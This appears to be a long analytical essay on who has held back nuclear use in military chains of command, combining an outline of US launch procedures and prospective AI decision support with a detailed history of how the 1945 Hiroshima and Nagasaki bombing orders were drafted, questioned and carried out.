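# Who Holds Back in a Military Chain of Command, and What AI Would Change

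## Command chains, and what counts as restraint

A nuclear strike takes many people. Someone has to detect an attack or judge a crisis, choose targets, advise the leader, give the order, send it on and carry it out. With some weapons, someone can still call the strike back. Here, the chain of command means this whole sequence of people and machines, and each step is a link. The phrase often means only the line of superiors who may give orders, but the wider meaning is more useful for asking who has prevented a strike, because sensors, planners and advisers determine much of what the person giving the order believes.

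No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, though leaders have considered it and warning systems have reported attacks that were not happening. Who or what prevented nuclear use has become a practical question, because software can now do more of the work in the chain of command. Suppose a computer could carry out every step after the president's order: checking it, sending it out, unlocking the weapons and firing them. That would remove little restraint if presidents were the ones who held back, but the loss could be grave if it was the officers who receive and carry out orders.

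### The links in the US chain

The first warning comes from infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a large rocket engine almost as soon as it fires. Ground stations pass the data to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace warning command; Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for US nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Radars could then identify an intercontinental missile in mid-flight about ten minutes after launch, according to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study of US launch authority. The duty teams also tell their commanders how confident they are that the attack is real. For that judgment, the military wants two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the official name for this check, "dual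 phenomenology". A president in a hurry could still order a launch before the radars had confirmed anything. Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official for nuclear strategy, told Knight-Boyle that even when confidence is very high "there is almost no such thing as absolute certainty".

Other people choose most of the targets years before a president would order a strike. The president issues guidance on what nuclear forces should achieve if deterrence fails, and the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff turn it into more detailed instructions. Military planners then pick targets and match weapons to them, while lawyers check the plans against the law of armed conflict. The result is a book of ready-made strike options, which a military aide carries near the president at all times in a briefcase called the football. After Jimmy Carter complained that the book was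 too dense, planners cut it down to what a later aide compared to a Denny's breakfast menu. The president can ask for an option that is not in the book, but in a crisis STRATCOM would have time to put together only a small strike, not one with hundreds of weapons.

The president joins an emergency conference to get advice. The STRATCOM commander would probably brief the options, and the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman would add their views if the president wanted them. Any of them might be unreachable. General Mark Milley, then Chairman, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command, according to a separate Congressional Research Service brief on launch authority.

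Under sole authority, only the US president can order nuclear use, and nobody else's consent is necessary. Harry Truman let the first two atomic bombings go ahead under an order that his Secretary of War and Army Chief of Staff had approved. After Nagasaki he claimed the decision for himself, and his National Security Council made this formal policy in 1948. Truman wanted to keep the bomb away from "some dashing lieutenant colonel". Knight-Boyle shows that the usual argument for sole authority has since reversed, and officials now defend it because one person can decide fast.

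Presidents have sometimes given part of that power away through predelegation, which is advance permission for commanders to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. Dwight Eisenhower began it in 1956 with air defence forces facing enemy bombers, and in 1959 he approved instructions for certain commanders who came under major attack and had no time or means to reach him. McGeorge Bundy, John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, warned in 1961 that a subordinate facing a substantial Russian military action "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". From 1957 to 1968, a standing order also required an automatic "full nuclear response" against the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Lyndon Johnson revised it on the unanimous advice of the aides who met with him. The last formal predelegation, to the commander of NORAD, appears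 to have ended in 1992.

A missile from Russian territory would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the US coast perhaps half that. After subtracting the time for detection, briefing and sending the order, some analysts estimate that a president would have under ten minutes to decide how to respond. Ronald Reagan wrote of having six minutes to respond to "a blip on a radar scope" and wondered how anyone could apply reason at such a time. This limit applies only if the president wants to fire before the attack lands. Missile submarines would probably survive a first strike, so the president could wait. There is also no such deadline when the president raises the subject of a strike with no missiles in the air.

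Transmitting a launch order takes about a minute. The president reads out a code from a card called the "biscuit", which proves the president's identity but doesn't unlock any weapons. The Pentagon command centre then converts the decision into an encrypted message of roughly 150 characters, containing the strike plan, the launch time and the codes that crews need to authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. People handle the order at every stage. Lin (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that no known system has a button that lets a leader ignite the missiles directly.

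Crews check the message against a sealed card from a locked safe, then carry out the order. On a submarine, a launch reportedly needs four people and about fifteen minutes. On land, five two-officer crews together control a squadron of 50 missiles. Each crew "votes" to launch by turning its keys at the same moment, and two votes are enough. The missiles could leave within two minutes of the order.

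This end of the chain has two safeguards. The two-person rule requires two authorized people to confirm and act independently, so that no one can launch alone. Electronic locks, called permissive action links, keep most US weapons from arming until someone enters the right code. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study of US nuclear command systems, notes that the designers of these safeguards meant them to slow the process down and leave room for human oversight. But both exist chiefly to stop unauthorized use. A valid order comes with the unlocking codes, so neither safeguard stops a president who has decided to strike.

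The last link is recall. Commanders can recall a bomber, but nobody can recall or disarm a long-range missile once it has left its silo or submarine.

### A test for restraint

Restraint is an act that stops, delays, narrows or ends a use of force, by someone able to permit it or carry it out. An episode qualifies if that person had the power to stop the force or let it happen, knew enough to choose, and used that power, and if the outcome would probably have been different had they not.

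This excludes much of what people remember as restraint. An officer who thinks an order is wrong but passes it on has only had a private doubt. An adviser who objects and loses the argument has only given advice, and the strike goes ahead. If the adviser wins, the restraint is still the decision-maker's, though the adviser may have supplied the reason for it. A crew that never receives the message, or cannot find its target through cloud, has been unable to act. This may save just as many lives, but it is not evidence about anyone's judgment.

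The hardest thing to establish is whether restraint changed the outcome. Six of the missile squadron's ten officers could show courage by refusing to turn their keys, but the missiles would still launch if the other two crews voted to launch. A similar problem arises at the other end of the chain, where officers assess warnings. An officer who dismisses a false alarm has prevented a war only if the people higher up would have believed the alarm and acted on it. There are usually several such people, and each has a chance to stop. The earlier in the chain someone acts, the more of these chances remain, and the weaker the claim that this person made the difference.

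Knowledge matters too. A missile officer can verify that an order is authentic, but cannot tell whether it is lawful or whether it answers a real attack, because the message carries, in Knight-Boyle's words, "effectively no context". The military does not ask crews to judge either question. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes 2026) examines a 2020 STRATCOM instruction that measures the reliability of this part of the chain as the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything necessary to commit the weapon. A crew's hesitation would presumably lower that figure, much as a dead radio would. Replacing today's missile crews with software might therefore remove less judgment than the picture of two officers with keys suggests. Operators in past crises sometimes knew more, or had more freedom to act, so their cases need separate treatment.

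Senior officers are better placed, at least when there is time. General Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called unexpectedly to order a strike, whoever took the call should "not say 'no'" but ask for more information and an explanation of why the conversation was happening. Officers have a legal duty to refuse an unlawful order, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Delaying or narrowing an order counts as restraint if it alters what happens, so a commander can show restraint without disobeying. But Kehler was predicting how officers would behave, and in a situation with no deadline. With missiles on the way, the same questions would use up the minutes the president needs.

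### Four positions on who held back

There are four main answers to the question of what has prevented nuclear use since 1945:

- Political leaders held back, because they had the final say and repeatedly declined to use it, sometimes when their military advisers wanted them to go further.
- Commanders held back, because senior officers questioned, slowed or softened orders and alerts before these could turn into strikes.
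- Operators held back, because at a few critical moments the person at the sensor or the weapon judged the situation better than the system around them did.
- Procedures, delay and luck did most of the work, because checks, slow communications and good fortune caught errors that nobody's wisdom would reliably have caught.

These explanations can all be partly true, even of a single crisis, but they have different implications for automation. Someone who credits leaders with restraint can accept a great deal of software below the president, provided that the president gets sound information, while someone who credits operators cannot. If restraint came from delay, a faster chain of command is more dangerous even with every human still in place.

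### Where AI enters the chain

Computers have helped with warning since the 1950s, when the SAGE air defence network used them to process radar data. In today's semi-automated systems, software helps to detect and track possible launches, and people interpret the results. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes what may come next. In 2024, Northrop Grumman was working on machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for AI that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

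The other way AI could enter the chain of command is through decision support, software that gathers, interprets or ranks information and options for a human who formally decides. Hays suggests that it could model how an adversary might respond to a given US move, or identify options that a president's advisers had overlooked. Some of this software may come from outside the nuclear system. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that the Pentagon's plan for a joint command network, built around AI that interprets incoming data, includes integrating nuclear command and control.

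How far this has gone is disputed. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), the retired general Jack Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. He thought it all but certain, though, that AI would enter through neighbouring systems such as intelligence. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, had told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". The two statements are consistent only if decision support falls outside the formal procedures, a distinction that a president with a few minutes to decide might not notice.

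Nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer make the launch decision. The United States, Britain, France and China have all said that humans will keep control of it, and Congress has declared that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out a president's order. Such promises are usually described as keeping a human in the loop, which means that a person must approve an action before a system takes it. The US version applies to "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President", so as written it covers both the warning given to the president and the crews who carry out the order. Lin finds it unclear how much of this the promise really includes. He imagines a chain in which software does everything from reading the satellites and radars to giving the national leader a confident recommendation. This would technically satisfy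 the requirement, since a human still decides, but that human would have only the software's information to go on.

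## How the atomic bombing order of 1945 was made, and who questioned it

The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki are the only times an order to use a nuclear weapon in war has been carried out. Several people in the chain of command had doubts, and some wrote them down before the bombs fell. Surviving memos, cables and diaries make it possible to examine what each of them did and could have done.

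### From a harbour to the middle of a city

American officials first discussed a target for the atomic bomb in May 1943, when the committee overseeing the Manhattan Project, the secret programme to build it, leaned towards the Japanese fleet at Truk, a naval base in the Pacific. One general suggested Tokyo, but others argued that a bomb that failed to explode should land in water too deep for the Japanese to salvage it. Malloy (2007), in *The Rules of Civilized Warfare*, traces how the target then shifted to cities without anyone senior in Washington deciding on the change. At the Los Alamos laboratory, a team under the naval officer William Parsons was designing both an underwater bomb and one that would explode in the air. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought this was too much work, and in early 1944 Parsons dropped the underwater version. The remaining design would flatten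 houses and light factories but do little damage to bunkers or warships. A bomber would have to release it from about 30,000 feet to escape the explosion, and a city was the surest target from that height.

On 25 April 1945, thirteen days into his presidency, Harry Truman had his first full briefing on the bomb, from Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, and General Leslie Groves, the project's military head. The briefing did not cover targets. Two days later a Target Committee of air force officers and Los Alamos scientists began work. It wanted urban areas at least three miles across, and it rejected small military targets unless they were inside a larger area the blast could damage. On 28 May it chose Kyoto, Hiroshima and Niigata. The members agreed to ignore the factories, which were small and mostly on the outskirts, and to aim the first bomb at the centre of the chosen city.

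George Marshall, the Army Chief of Staff, suggested a quite different approach to Stimson on 29 May. He said the bomb might first be used on "straight military objectives such as a large naval installation". If that did not produce a result, the United States could name several manufacturing areas, warn people to leave and then destroy those areas. Malloy thinks neither man yet knew what the Target Committee had recommended. When they found out the next morning, they objected, and Groves reported that they "did not approve the three targets we had selected, particularly Kyoto".

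The argument resumed on 31 May in the Interim Committee, a group of senior advisers on atomic policy. Targeting was not really the committee's job, but it came up after lunch, when Marshall had already left for another engagement. Stimson insisted that they could not "concentrate on a civilian area", though he also wanted to impress as many inhabitants as possible. James Conant, a scientist and administrator, proposed a compromise target, a vital war plant that employed many workers and was "closely surrounded by workers' houses". Stimson agreed. Groves knew that the Target Committee had decided to ignore factories, but there is no evidence that he told Stimson. Even Robert Newman, a historian who strongly supports the bombings, concedes that the meeting might have ended differently if Marshall had stayed.

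The committee recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, on this kind of mixed target, and without a specific warning about the weapon.

### Marshall, Bard and the scientists

Marshall had the most power of all the doubters below the president. He was the Army's senior officer, and he knew what the bomb was for. On 13 June he proposed an alternative, telling Groves that Kokura, a city with an enormous arsenal, would be the best target. Kokura went on the list, presumably because of him, but Hiroshima stayed there too, and six weeks later Marshall approved an order that let commanders in the Pacific choose between them. His conduct fails the test for restraint because he tried to narrow the use of force but then approved the wider version.

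History News Network's *New Information Spotlights General Dwight D. Eisenhower's Early Misgivings* describes Marshall as the only high-level official whose doubts about bombing cities were recorded before Hiroshima. This seems too strong, because Stimson had written to Truman on 16 May that the rule of sparing civilians should apply "as far as possible to the use of any new weapons". Like Marshall, Stimson later approved the order, although he kept Kyoto off the target list.

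Ralph Bard, Under Secretary of the Navy, sat on the Interim Committee and at first agreed with its recommendations. On 27 June he changed his mind about one of them and proposed a "preliminary warning" to Japan, so that the United States would keep its standing as a "great humanitarian nation". His memorandum reached Stimson. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, describes a dispute over whether Bard also put the case to Truman. The historian Gar Alperovitz cites evidence that he did. Barton Bernstein replies that Bard later denied any such meeting and that the White House appointment logs support his denial. Bard's advice did not prevail in either case, and the Potsdam Declaration, the Allied ultimatum of 26 July, threatened Japan with "prompt and utter destruction" without mentioning the bomb.

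Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory went further. In June a committee under the physicist James Franck opposed a surprise attack and proposed a demonstration on a "desert or a barren island". It argued mainly from what it expected after the war. It expected a nuclear arms race to begin the morning after the United States revealed the weapon, and thought international control would be much harder if the Americans had used it first. Arthur Compton, the laboratory's director, forwarded the report to Stimson with a letter giving his own reservations. Four days after the date of the letter, Stimson's scientific panel, which included Compton and Oppenheimer, supported military use.

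Parsons had already argued against a demonstration in 1944, when he complained to Groves about "tender souls" at Los Alamos. He wrote that a desert explosion would disappoint everyone who watched it because it would not take place "one thousand feet over Times Square". There was also a practical objection in June 1945 that an announced demonstration might fail, since nobody had yet exploded an atomic bomb. Malloy finds that the panel, despite its united report, was badly divided over whether military use was necessary and what "military use" meant, and that one member, Ernest Lawrence, apparently argued for a demonstration.

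Leo Szilard, a physicist who had worked on the Franck report, made a last attempt with a petition dated 17 July, which nearly 70 project scientists signed. It called on Truman to publish detailed surrender terms and warned of an arms race, but it did not rule out military use. Truman had left for Europe and never saw it. By then the petition could not realistically have delayed the first bomb, because the cruiser *Indianapolis* had left San Francisco on 16 July with part of the bomb's uranium.

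The test gives much the same result for Franck and Szilard as for Bard. They understood the weapon better than almost anyone who ordered its use, but the decision was not theirs, and the bomb no longer depended on their work in Chicago.

### Drafting the directive

The written order took four days to draft and approve. Truman, Stimson and Marshall were at Potsdam, outside Berlin, for the conference with Stalin and Churchill, and General Thomas Handy was standing in for Marshall in Washington. On 22 July Marshall cabled Handy to ask for a draft. Groves wrote it, and Handy sent it to Potsdam on the 24th. The next day Marshall answered in one line that the Secretary of War "approves Groves directive", and Handy signed. General Carl Spaatz, who was about to take command of the strategic air forces in the Pacific, received the order in Washington.

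General Groves, who had directed the building of the bomb, had therefore also written the order to use it. While Stimson waited for the draft, he pressed Henry Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces, on three consecutive days about targets, including the effect on "surrounding communities" and the killing of women and children. Arnold sent an aide to Washington to consult Groves and Spaatz and told Stimson he would have to wait for the result. Meanwhile, Arnold urged that, because of the weather, Spaatz should have as much freedom as possible to choose the city and the timing, and his view prevailed.

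Truman's part is hard to establish. The Department of Energy's *Handy to Spaatz, National Archives (July 25, 1945)* assumes that he gave the ultimate authorization. He almost certainly discussed the directive before Stimson approved it, but *Four Days in May* (Malloy, 2009) points out that he never signed this or any other order to use the bomb against Japan. Craven and Cate, who edited the official air force history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II* (1953), were puzzled that Handy had signed the day before the Potsdam ultimatum, and wrote to Truman about it. He replied that the directive had only "set the military wheels in motion" and that he made the final decision later, on a ship in the mid-Atlantic.

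Truman may have made up his mind there, but the officers in the Pacific did not need to hear from him because they already had their order. Groves told an interviewer around 1963 that people imagined a formal paper from the president naming a place and a date. "That is not the way it was done", he said. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who has published the transcript among the documents for *The Most Awful Responsibility*, warns that Groves's recollections are self-justifying, but on this point they fit the paperwork. Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, calls Truman's part "a decision not to override previous plans to use the bomb".

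### What the order required

The directive, Handy's *Memo for General Carl Spaatz* (1945), has four numbered paragraphs and fits on a page.

The first concerns the 509th Composite Group, the specially trained bomber unit on the Pacific island of Tinian, which "will deliver its first special bomb as soon as weather will permit visual bombing". This was an instruction that Spaatz could carry out without further permission. The earliest date was "about 3 August", and he could choose among Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata and Nagasaki. Visual bombing meant that the bombardier had to see the target instead of relying on radar, which was less accurate. Accuracy mattered because there were only two bombs. Spaatz was also to send extra aircraft with scientists to observe the explosion from several miles away.

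The directive's second paragraph ordered that additional bombs be dropped on the same list of cities "as soon as made ready by the project staff". Nobody had to decide on a second attack or look at the results of the first. The directive was therefore a standing order, in force until someone cancelled it, and the pace of the bombing depended on the pace of production. Spaatz needed further instructions only for cities not on the list.

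Under the order's third paragraph, only Stimson and Truman could release information about the weapon. Commanders needed specific permission in advance to issue a communiqué, but no further permission to drop an atomic bomb on a second city.

The last paragraph names Stimson and Marshall as having approved the order. Spaatz was to take copies "for their information" to General MacArthur and Admiral Nimitz, the two senior commanders in the Pacific, who had no say in the order. The order mentions Truman, by his office, only in the paragraph about publicity.

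The directive contains nothing about military objectives inside the cities or what to do if Japan offered to surrender before the first mission. Craven and Cate note that Washington could still have cancelled the order by radio, so the political leaders never lost the power to stop the attacks. But they would have had to use it on their own initiative, because the order gave nobody a reason to check with them again.

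Few people further down the chain of command knew who had given the order. The Joint Chiefs of Staff as a body had no part in it, and instructions for the 509th skipped most of the usual channels. Even after the surrender, Spaatz's headquarters could only suppose in a report that the authority "must have originated at a level of approximately the Big Three", meaning Truman, Churchill and Stalin.

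### Spaatz

Burr writes that top air force commanders "apparently" did not want to take responsibility for the first use of the atomic bomb on cities, and so sought formal authorization from Marshall. He does not name Spaatz, the commander who would have to carry out the order. Spaatz has a reputation as the general who would not drop the bomb on verbal orders, but Burr's account is a little weaker than that.

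The demand for written orders probably did not make any superior think again, which is how such a demand can act as a restraint. The draft gave Stimson and Marshall, who had both objected in May, a last chance to object, but they approved it within a day of its dispatch. The demand did not delay the bombing either, since by Groves's reckoning the bomb could not have been ready before 31 July. The commanders gained a document showing that the responsibility lay higher up. It also gave them more freedom than they may have wanted, because it authorized the next bomb as well as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

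Spaatz reached Guam on 29 July and questioned his orders two days later. Intelligence reports indicated that every city on the list except Hiroshima had camps for Allied prisoners of war in or near it. He sent two urgent messages asking for high-level guidance. Officials in Washington debated whether to take the matter to Stimson, and then Groves replied himself. He said that the targets would "remain unchanged", but that Spaatz could choose to put Hiroshima first.

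This was the closest Spaatz came to holding back. He had the bomb, discretion over the date, and a stated concern for Allied prisoners that nobody in Washington could dismiss as squeamishness. His question influenced which city the 509th would attack first, but it did not reduce the force used. The reply also shows that referring a question upwards achieves little when it stops at the person most committed to going ahead.

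On 11 August, two days after Nagasaki, Spaatz wrote in his diary that he had been "not in favor of it" when the bomb was first discussed with him in Washington, "just as I have never favored the destruction of cities as such". Malloy takes the entry as evidence of real misgivings, and it may well be, since most air force field commanders had disliked area bombing throughout the war. But Spaatz wrote the entry after both attacks, about a conversation for which there seems to be no record from the time. Nor does the entry show that he acted on his misgivings. He could have passed up a few days with doubtful weather forecasts, or asked Washington to confirm the order after the Potsdam ultimatum and again after Hiroshima. Nothing suggests that he did any of these things, and he was waiting to decorate the pilot when the *Enola Gay* landed after the first mission.

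Spaatz was also helping to plan the next attack. Malloy finds that on 10 August, the day before the diary entry, Spaatz and the other commanders in the Pacific discussed targets for a third bomb, but Malloy does not name them. The only more specific account is weak because it rests on memory. In Warbird Forum's *The third bomb*, Daniel Ford recalls radio messages that he read in Spaatz's papers in 1995. As he remembers them, Spaatz's command wanted to bomb Tokyo as a wake-up call to a government that was stalling over surrender, and someone, presumably Arnold, replied that the target would be Sapporo. If Ford's memory is right, Spaatz's headquarters was asking to add the capital to the target list even though Spaatz disliked the destruction of cities. The July directive required new instructions only for attacks on targets other than the four it approved, and neither Tokyo nor Sapporo was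 among them.

Another general in Spaatz's place would very likely have carried out the same order, so a refusal might have delayed the bombing only by days, though days mattered in August 1945. Spaatz is best described as a commander who didn't act on his doubts even though he had some room to do so.

### What the aircrews knew and decided

For most of the 509th's training, only its commander, Colonel Paul Tibbets, knew what the unit was for. His men knew they would drop a special kind of bomb, which they called "the gimmick". In late July they flew practice missions over Japan with large conventional bombs, in the same small formations and at the same height as the real attack. On 4 August the crews chosen for the first mission learned that the weapon would have the force of 20,000 tons of TNT, but their briefers did not tell them it was atomic.

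The crews had about a day and a half to think about what they were going to do, and they had incomplete information. Craven and Cate record surprise at the briefing but no objections. Parsons, however, who had designed the bomb for use against cities and flew on the *Enola Gay* to arm it, knew everything.

The crews made some decisions themselves. The Target Committee had left the choice of aiming points to the base on Tinian, where the bombardier Thomas Ferebee and the navigator Theodore Van Kirk picked a T-shaped bridge in the centre of Hiroshima because it was easy to recognise from the air. More than fifty years later, Tibbets still insisted that such choices "did not have to be cleared with anyone". The men used this freedom to damage as much of the city as possible, as their instructions intended.

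Bad weather delayed the mission for several days. Cables from Tinian on 3 and 4 August reported unfavourable conditions. Curtis LeMay, Spaatz's chief of staff, was responsible for deciding when the mission would go ahead. The planes took off early on 6 August. Three weather aircraft flew ahead, one each to Hiroshima, Kokura and Nagasaki, and Tibbets was to choose between the cities based on their reports. If cloud hid all three, he was to bring the bomb back. About an hour before the drop, he heard that Hiroshima was mostly clear. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey later estimated that 70,000 to 80,000 people were killed there.

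None of this delay was restraint. Had the weather been good on 3 August, Hiroshima would probably have had three days less.

The weather also determined the date of the second attack. Planners on the islands had apparently meant to wait until 11 August, but they moved the attack up to the 9th because forecasters expected bad weather on the 11th. No document shows anyone asking Washington whether Japan should have more time to respond to the first bomb, and the directive did not require anyone to ask.

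Major Charles Sweeney took off with the second bomb for Kokura and its arsenal, the target Marshall had preferred. He lost about three-quarters of an hour circling a meeting point, waiting for an observation plane that he never saw. When he reached Kokura, the bombardier, Kermit Beahan, made three runs without seeing the target. Craven and Cate blame cloud, while Malloy blames smoke from fires in nearby Yawata, which American bombers had attacked with incendiaries the day before. By then Sweeney was short of fuel, partly because 600 gallons were trapped in a tank he could not use, and Japanese fighters were coming up to investigate. He turned towards Nagasaki.

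On the way to Nagasaki, Sweeney consulted Beahan and Commander Frederick Ashworth, the naval officer in charge of the bomb. They agreed to make a single run and to drop by radar if they had to. Dropping by radar was against orders, and Ashworth took responsibility for it. They flew nearly all of the run by radar, but at the last moment Beahan found a hole in the cloud and aimed by eye. Sweeney then made an emergency landing on Okinawa with only a few gallons of fuel left.

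The only time an atomic bomber crew prepared to break its orders in 1945, it did so to carry out an attack. This does not count heavily against the three men, who had too little fuel to keep looking for a gap in the clouds and probably too little to get the bomb back to Tinian. But the rule requiring visual bombing was the only condition in the directive that could have stopped a mission once it was in the air, and the men on board set it aside when it became inconvenient.

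The Nagasaki bomb exploded over an industrial valley, and hills shielded much of the main residential area. The sources disagree about how far off target this was. The field orders named an arms works in that valley, but the 509th's planning summary put the aiming point in the city's commercial district, and Malloy accepts that location. About 35,000 people died at once, roughly half as many as at Hiroshima, although the bomb was more powerful. Cloud and terrain probably saved tens of thousands of lives at Nagasaki and Kokura that day, without anyone having decided to spare them.

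### Would tighter control have spared Nagasaki?

According to Burr's summary, Bernstein and Martin Sherwin, another historian of the bomb, argue that the bombing of Nagasaki could have been avoided if leaders in Washington had kept tight control of the bombs instead of delegating it to Groves. In their view, Hiroshima and the Soviet declaration of war on 8 August would have been enough to make Japan surrender. But Robert Maddox thinks the second bomb was necessary because hardliners in Tokyo could have minimised a single explosion or explained it away.

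The evidence is mixed on whether Japan's leaders were ready to surrender before the bombing of Nagasaki. After Hiroshima, the foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, advised the cabinet to surrender, and the emperor told him that an early end to the war was the priority. Japan's inner council was already discussing terms when the bomb fell on Nagasaki. But the army had insisted on waiting for more facts about Hiroshima, and in its communiqué it admitted only to "considerable damage" from a new type of bomb. Historians still disagree about how much the Soviet attack contributed to the surrender, which Tsuyoshi Hasegawa considers decisive and Richard Frank does not.

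But Maddox's argument is about whether the second bomb was useful, and it could be correct even if the system of control was bad. If someone in Washington had weighed the same considerations, they might also have ordered the attack. But a weather forecast determined the date, and Wellerstein doubts that Truman understood that two bombs would fall in quick succession.

It is harder to show that anyone in Washington would have used the extra control to wait. The idea that two bombs were "enough" dates from after the surrender, as Wellerstein's blog post *The third shot and beyond* (2012) explains, and in early August nobody knew how many it would take. As late as 13 August, a general involved in planning the Pacific war was discussing the next bomb by telephone with one of Groves's assistants. The best evidence for Bernstein and Sherwin is that Truman took control of the bombs on 10 August,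 so he was capable of halting their use once he faced the question. But by then he had a Japanese offer to surrender, which he did not have on the 8th. A rule requiring his approval for each bomb would have given him a chance to spare Nagasaki, but he would have had to decide, within three days of promising Japan "a rain of ruin from the air", that one bomb might be enough.

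## The case that political leaders held back

In 1945, two civilians at the top of the chain of command changed the plan for the atomic attacks. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, removed Kyoto from the target list and kept it off. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his permission. Several generals, officials and scientists had doubts that year, but none of them saved a city from attack.

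Political leaders also have a general reason to hold back. They have to deal with the peace that follows a war, while the officers below them have an operation to carry out. Stimson made almost exactly this argument for sparing Kyoto.

### Kyoto

The Target Committee had made Kyoto its first choice. One reason, according to Malloy, was that Kyoto was Japan's intellectual centre, so its people would be "better able to appreciate the significance of the weapon". On 30 May Stimson called General Groves to his office and asked for the list. Groves said he would rather show it to Marshall first. By Groves's later account, Stimson answered, "On this matter I am the kingpin", and made him send for the report. Stimson then objected to Kyoto because it was the cultural capital of Japan, and said the choice of targets should depend on the position the United States would hold in history after the war.

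Wellerstein, in *Henry Stimson didn't go to Kyoto on his honeymoon* (2023), finds no support in Stimson's diaries or in any serious biography for the popular story that Stimson saved Kyoto because he had spent his honeymoon there. Stimson married in 1893, and his two known visits were a few days of sightseeing in 1926 and a single night in 1929. The earliest mention of a honeymoon that Wellerstein could find is in a British newspaper from 2002. The story makes the decision look like a whim, although Stimson had to defend it for eight weeks.

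Groves kept trying to put Kyoto back on the list. On 21 July George Harrison, Stimson's assistant for atomic matters, cabled Stimson at Potsdam that all the military advisers in Washington "definitely favor your pet city" and wanted to be free to make Kyoto their first choice. In reply, Stimson asked for the names of possible targets, "always excluding the particular place against which I have decided", and added that the "highest authority", meaning Truman, had confirmed his decision. Both messages are in *Department of the Army Files*.

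Stimson went to Truman about Kyoto on 22 July and again on the 24th. Wellerstein thinks he went because he feared, correctly, that Groves and his staff would not accept a civilian's ruling on what they saw as an operational question. Stimson told Truman that bombing Kyoto would be a "wanton act" that could leave the Japanese so bitter that they would side with the Russians after the war. By Stimson's account, Truman agreed "with the utmost emphasis". At least one general, Arnold, also told Stimson that he thought Kyoto should be left alone.

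Stimson's decision passes the test for restraint more clearly than any other act in 1945. He knew what the planners intended, had the power to forbid it, and used that power. His decision also changed the outcome. Groves said in an interview around 1963 that Kyoto "would have been the first city bombed" and that the city ought to put up a statue to Stimson. Groves is an unreliable witness about his own conduct, but he is more credible here because he was crediting a man who had overruled him.

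But Stimson's restraint protected only one city, of about a million people. It did not reduce the number of bombs or move the aiming points away from city centres. On 23 July Harrison (1945) sent a list that left out Kyoto and named Hiroshima, Kokura and Niigata, in that order. Two days later the directive to Spaatz added Nagasaki. Stimson's motives were also mixed. On 6 June he had told Truman that he did not want the United States to "get the reputation of outdoing Hitler in atrocities" by burning Japanese cities. In the same conversation he worried that the air force would leave no city intact enough for the new weapon to "show its strength".

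### The halt of 10 August

On 10 August Groves told Marshall that the next bomb, which he had expected on the 24th, was ahead of schedule. Its core could leave for the Pacific on 12 or 13 August, and the bomb would be ready for the first suitable weather after 17 or 18 August. Under the standing order of 25 July, Spaatz could have dropped it on any of the listed cities without asking anyone. Marshall wrote at the bottom of the memo that it was "not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President".

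That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had given orders to stop the atomic bombing. According to the diary of Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, Truman's reasons were that "the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible" and that he did not like killing "all those kids". Burr reads Marshall's note as carrying out Truman's instruction. This is probably right, although no one knows exactly when Marshall saw the memo, and no written order from Truman to Marshall has been found.

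Groves later claimed some of the credit. The George C. Marshall Foundation's *Gen. Marshall and Gen. Groves, August 1945* (2023) recounts his claim that he recommended holding back the shipment and that Marshall agreed to wait until noon on 13 August. By his account, when the deadline passed and he could not reach Marshall or Stimson, he kept the material in the United States on his own authority. The Foundation's library director checked Marshall's calendar for that morning, which was full, and suspects there is more to the story. In the notes to the documents for *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein finds that Groves was doing everything he could to get the third bomb ready and belonged to a group of generals who wanted to increase the pressure to use it.

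The halt is limited evidence of restraint because it probably saved nobody that August. The third bomb could not have been used before 17 August, and Japan surrendered on the 14th. Truman could not have known on the 10th that Japan would surrender so soon, so the order is still good evidence of what he was willing to do. Its importance lies in the rule it created for later bombs.

### What Truman thought he had approved

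Truman found the deaths of another 100,000 people too horrible, yet he had already let two such attacks go ahead. Wellerstein argues in his 2025 book *The Most Awful Responsibility* that this was because Truman had not understood what he was approving. His *What You May Not Know About Truman* gives a short version of the argument.

Truman was asked to do little, and Groves described the president's role as "one of noninterference". Wellerstein finds that Kyoto was the only targeting question Truman took a direct part in, so most of what he believed about the targets could have come from his talks with Stimson about Kyoto.

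Wellerstein thinks Stimson was so determined to save Kyoto that he exaggerated how different it was from Hiroshima, and that Truman came away believing he had chosen a military base over a city. The main evidence is Truman's private journal for 25 July, where he wrote that he had told Stimson to aim the bomb at "military objectives and soldiers and sailors" and to spare women and children. He added, "The target will be a purely military one". But Stimson's diary entry about their talk on 24 July covers Japanese bitterness and Soviet influence, and does not mention sparing civilians elsewhere.

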